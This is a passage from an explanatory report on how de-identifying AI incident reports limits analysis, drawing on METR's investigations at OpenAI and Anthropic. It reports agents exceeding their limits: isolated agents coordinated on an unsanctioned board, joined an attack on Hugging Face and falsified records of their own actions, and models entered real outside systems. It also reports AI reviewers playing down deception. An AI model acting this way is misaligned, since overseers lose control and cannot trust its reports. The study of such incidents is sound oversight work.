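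| Who knew? | The company did, from 12 January | Staff had raised the fault, but not when or with whom | Only if the form has a category for earlier warnings | No |

Even the full report leaves two questions unanswered, because none of its twelve fields gives the number of tasks or describes the repair. Adding both details would help analysts more than naming the hospital would.

### Looking for the same fault elsewhere

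Without the entry "Scheduler 4.2", a reader can't check whether another organisation runs the same faulty software. Company A can warn its forty hospitals, but it may not know about a clinic that bought the agent through a reseller. The clinic would recognise the version number, but it couldn't identify its software from the description "an agent with lasting memory".

The test that comes with the members' version largely makes up for the loss for other developers, but it doesn't help an analyst searching old reports, because nobody can run a test on a written description. The receiving body could keep the product's version number and search for the analyst, answering only whether it holds another report about the same version. It would have to limit these searches, because a long series of answers could identify the product.

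Finding related cases is hard even for a company that can read all its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. In August, while collecting material for an outside evaluator, the company discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

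One evaluation partner had built all four tests, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. With that detail, other developers know to check tests from the same supplier. A count of four incidents would have omitted it, as would a narrative that removed every organisation's role along with its name.

### Telling one cause from another

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from its task, tools and information, and cognitive errors come from how it understood or acted on these. In Company A's case, a cause from any of the three groups could plausibly explain the wrong message.

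| Possible explanation | Group | Evidence that would confirm it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software around the model carried an address from one booking into the next | System factor | Memory contents and system documentation | Separate patients' records in memory |
| The hospital's address book supplied the wrong address | Contextual factor | The address book's exact reply | Correct the address book |
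| The agent saw both addresses and chose the wrong one | Cognitive error | The agent's reasoning text | Change its instructions or training |

All three causes look the same to a patient and fit the category "message to the wrong recipient". The narrative presents the first explanation to other developers as a finding. If Company A got the cause wrong, the other seven might separate their patients' records without fixing the real fault, and they would have no log in which to discover the mistake.

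Developers find causes hard to establish. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering in April 2025, the company thought that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, might have caused the problem in combination.

According to the paper, collections based on public information can't settle such questions because they lack activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. Companies that contribute voluntarily usually leave out sensitive material such as reasoning text. Analysts can still learn from these collections that an agent leaked data, but they will often have to guess whether an attacker tricked it.

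*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the fields in two public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, using May 2024 data. Only six fields appeared in both: an incident number, a title, a description, the date, the developer and the organisation using the system.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in May 2024 | 657 | 905 |
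| Field for who was harmed | Yes | No comparable field |
| Fields for sector and country | No | Yes |
| Data on harm | Included in weekly downloads | For premium members only |
| Contributors' details | Public | Withheld |

An analyst looking for failures in healthcare could filter AIAAIC by sector but had to read the other database's descriptions one at a time. Agarwal and Nene found that neither collection had enough detail to analyse cause, context and impact thoroughly or to judge severity. The databases may have added fields since then, but they would still lack any logs that contributors haven't sent.

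A members' exchange has the opposite weakness: it explains the mechanism but hides the developer. An analyst with access to both kinds of source could learn more than either reveals alone, but someone trying to identify Company A could also combine them.

### Why reports don't give a rate

The number of reports that a company files is the product of four things:

reports = tasks × incidents per task × share noticed × share reported

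Suppose two developers each have 40 incidents in a million tasks. One monitors its agents well, notices 36 incidents and reports 18. The other notices 12 and reports 3. The second developer looks six times safer, although their products are equally dangerous.

Filling in every field of all 21 reports would not correct this, because the missing information is about the 59 incidents that were never reported. Compulsory reporting would only partly help. If both developers reported every incident they noticed, the totals would be 36 and 12, and the developer with poor monitoring would still look better. NASA tells users of its aviation database that voluntary reports can't show how widespread a problem is. The number of reports does give a minimum for the number of events, provided that no event is counted twice.

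It is also hard to choose which number of tasks to use when calculating an incident rate. Anthropic's first 141,000 transcripts contained three incidents, or one in 47,000. The later 481 million contained four, or one in about 120 million, which is roughly 2,500 times lower. But most transcripts in the larger set showed no sign of internet access, so the second rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it can reach real systems.

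To measure a rate, the receiving body would have to check a random sample of each developer's tasks in the same way, whether or not anyone had complained. This works for common faults, but rare ones require a much larger sample. An auditor would have to check about three million tasks and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million. AI models can read that many, but Anthropic's first scan also relied on an AI search.

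### Checking the repair and the warning

Company A's agent sent about eleven wrong messages a day before it was repaired. If it sent four a day afterwards, the repair would have helped but not solved the problem. Readers of the members' version couldn't tell whether four was an improvement, because they know only that the fault affected 100 to 500 people over two to four weeks, which could mean anything from 3.6 to 36 messages a day.

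Hiding the developer's name makes it harder to interpret a repeated fault. Suppose Company A reports a memory fault and repairs it, and a second report of the same fault arrives a year later. If the second report also comes from Company A, the repair probably failed and other developers should stop copying it. If it comes from Company B, the repair may be sound, but the warning may not have reached the right people. The receiving body can distinguish these cases for as long as it keeps the names, but readers can't unless it tells them which case applies.

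A report can show who knew about a fault with very little identifying detail. "A senior engineer warned the product manager in writing seven weeks earlier, and the manager postponed the repair" names nobody. (The manager's part is invented, since the twelve fields don't include a manager.) Other companies would learn more from this than from "staff had raised the fault beforehand", which would be equally true if someone had mentioned it the previous afternoon. A company that includes such a sentence loses protection from liability, and de-identification provides that protection only while nobody guesses the name.

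### Outsiders inside OpenAI

Two cases from 2026 make it possible to compare what outsiders saw with what the public could read. In both, the outsiders came from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July, which regulators in California and Europe treated very differently. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning text, which OpenAI said it had not redacted. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

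OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered (26 June to 13 July) and agreed seven questions with the team. METR could describe the general scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't already public.

The team found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how a program was scoring their work, rather than to steal the answers. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. METR saw only small-scale falsification, but analysts still can't assume that an agent's log is accurate just because the company shared it unaltered.

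Redaction leaves readers with less detail. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 verbatim quotations in the public report, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about the training and use of the research model behind roughly 95% of the agents. METR stated that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

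The agreed scope cost more than the redactions did, as the five questions show.

| Question | What the public report shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Has this happened elsewhere? | The agents used other, less important message boards too | Whether they used the main board to attack anyone else, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern |
| What caused it? | The agents' reasons for joining, in their own reasoning text | How training produced this behaviour |
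| How common is it? | About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in these tests used the main board | How often agents do this in other work |
| Did the repair work? | Nothing | Whether OpenAI's planned changes would prevent another attack |
| Who knew? | Researchers said the models had tended to improvise such boards since at least May | Who at OpenAI had noticed by July, and what they did about it |

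According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that later investigations go further, with outsiders tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's countermeasures deal with the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

The visits also show that a partial record can mislead analysts. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit the team received a broader set of 1,196, chosen because the agents had used the message board. The investigators learned only then that a term they had taken for a stage in a group project was the name of an agent. Readers who have only a finished narrative cannot catch that kind of mistake.

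Even full access would not have guaranteed a correct reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process), so the team had AI agents do most of the reading. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another played down a plainly deceptive action. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the team.

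Voluntary access also gives companies some influence over an investigation, because they can refuse later ones. METR disclosed that its investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions.

### What Anthropic's public report left out

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed for METR whether Anthropic was right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that their developer didn't intend (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing.

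The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or training. A company that relies on those limits becomes less safe as its models improve, even if it changes nothing else.

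A reader of the public version could therefore have reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, and can't check the reviewers' judgement because the examples remain private.

Anthropic later withheld more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

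An incident platform could copy that table with little effort. If Company A's narrative ended with "the full report also contains a log, an alarm setting and a dated warning", readers would know which conclusions to treat as tentative. A small platform would need to write this list carefully, because mentioning a dated warning reveals nearly as much as the field itself.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists need enough evidence to form their own view, not just verdicts, because otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra adds that AI companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish, and that private sharing between them has proved very difficult. If so, a members' exchange may be a poorer substitute for publication than its supporters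 hope. The argument is strongest for evidence about how models behave and how companies monitor them, and weaker for Company A's log, where the evidence is largely patients' data.

The two cases show that withheld material can change a careful reader's conclusions, but not how often it does so or whether hidden evidence usually makes a company look worse. Both companies chose to admit the outsiders, and more secretive companies may differ. Neither case tested the removal of names, since everyone knew which company was involved. Anthropic's document was also a risk assessment, not an incident report.

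Both cases also depend on one organisation's judgement. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. This is a good reason not to treat METR's approval as an audit, but a weaker reason to dismiss the finding about monitoring, which was unfavourable to Anthropic.

### One event, three reports

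Hiding identities can also make a single event look like several, for example if Company A, the hospital and one patient each report the misdirected messages to a different receiving body.

| Sender | Original report | Entry after de-identification |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | Memory fault in Scheduler 4.2 from 2 March, 212 people | Fault in agent memory, first half of 2026, 100 to 500 people |
| Hospital | Scheduling software e-mailed the wrong people in March, 212 patients | Message to the wrong recipient, first half of 2026, 100 to 500 people |
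| Patient | A stranger received notice of my clinic visit on 9 March | Exposure of personal data, first half of 2026, one person |

An analyst who combines the three collections would mistakenly count three incidents affecting between 201 and 1,001 people. Conversely, if Company B had its own memory fault that spring, the analyst might take its report for a duplicate and delete it.

Public databases also overlap. Agarwal and Nene list AIAAIC as the submitter of 25 incidents in the AI Incident Database. These probably appear in both collections, so adding the two totals, 657 and 905, would count them twice, along with any other incidents recorded independently in both.

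When all the reports go to one body, it can match them before removing the names, as NASA does. Separate bodies need a way to link reports about the same event, and a shared case number is the simplest. The exchange gives Company A a number, Company A passes it to the hospital, and both quote it in every report about the event. The patient can quote it too if it appears in the hospital's letter about the breach.

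The letter, however, names the hospital. If the published account carries the same number, any journalist who sees the letter can match the two with certainty and identify the hospital, even though the dates and figures are blurred. The receiving bodies should therefore keep the number in their own files and not publish it.

**Keyed pseudonyms** link reports by organisation. The receiving body feeds a company's registration number and a secret key into a mathematical function, which produces a code such as 7F3A. The same company always gets the same code, and nobody can work out the name from the code without the key. If the function used no key, a competitor could quickly calculate the codes for all eight developers and see which one matched.

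The code would let a reader see whether last year's repair failed, but it also lets readers combine clues. Suppose three reports carry the code 7F3A:

- The details of one fit developers A, B, C and D.
- Those of another fit A, B, E and F.
- Those of the last fit A, C, E and G.

Each report could have come from any of four companies and might pass a re-identification test by itself. But only Company A fits all three reports. Once a reader has identified it, they can also link it to every earlier and later report with the same code.

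Changing the key each year would limit the damage, but readers could no longer follow a company from one year to the next. With eight members, it is better for the receiving body to keep the codes to itself and publish only an occasional result, such as "a repair that we described last year has failed". Two receiving bodies could also share a key and compare codes without exchanging names, but anyone who stole that key could identify the companies in both collections.

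Linked reports also help analysts avoid double counting and roughly estimate how many incidents are missing. Suppose developers report 20 incidents and their clients report 15, with six appearing in both lists. Together they have reported 29 separate incidents, not 35. If clients notice incidents independently of developers, the six matches also suggest that developers report about 40% of incidents (six of 15), which would put the true total at around 50. This estimate is too low because serious incidents are more likely to reach both lists.

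### Measuring whether a platform works

The number of reports is a poor measure of success because it rises both when members become more honest and when their products get worse. Four other measures better reflect the platform's purpose. The results below are invented.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result for the memory fault | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat faults caught | Members that found the fault before it hurt anyone, out of all other members that had it | Two of three | Members may hide an incident that the warning should have prevented |
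| Time to warning | Days from the company's discovery to the alert, and from its report to the alert | 20 and 2 | A vague alert can be very fast |
| Repairs made by others | Other members that changed their product and passed a new test | Three | A trivial repair counts as much as a vital one |
| Re-identifications | Released reports for which a tester or outsider named the company and gave a sound reason | None in 20 reports | A reader who guesses correctly may tell nobody |

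Time to warning needs two figures, one for how long the company takes to report and one for how long the receiving body takes to act, because delays at each stage are different problems. Here Company A spent 18 days deciding whether to report and the receiving body took only two, so hiring more analysts would barely shorten the delay.

If testers fail to identify any company in 20 reports, the true re-identification rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), even if the testers are as skilled as real readers. The platform should also consider re-identification and the detection of repeat faults together, because it could avoid all re-identifications by releasing nothing, or catch more repeat faults by naming every company.

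In a group of only eight members, even these results are sensitive. A finding that three members repaired a memory fault would interest their customers, so the receiving body should keep the figures for single faults private and publish only combined results covering several years.

None of the four measures directly shows what analysts lose through de-identification, but a platform could test this with closed cases. It would give some analysts the full report, others the narrative and others the categories, and no analyst would see two versions of the same case. All would answer the same five questions, and a separate panel with access to the full file would mark the answers. If readers of the narrative found the cause nearly as often as readers of the log, the platform would have good reason to withhold the log from most analysts. If they did much worse, it could restore one detail at a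 time, starting with the software version, to see which one improved their answers.
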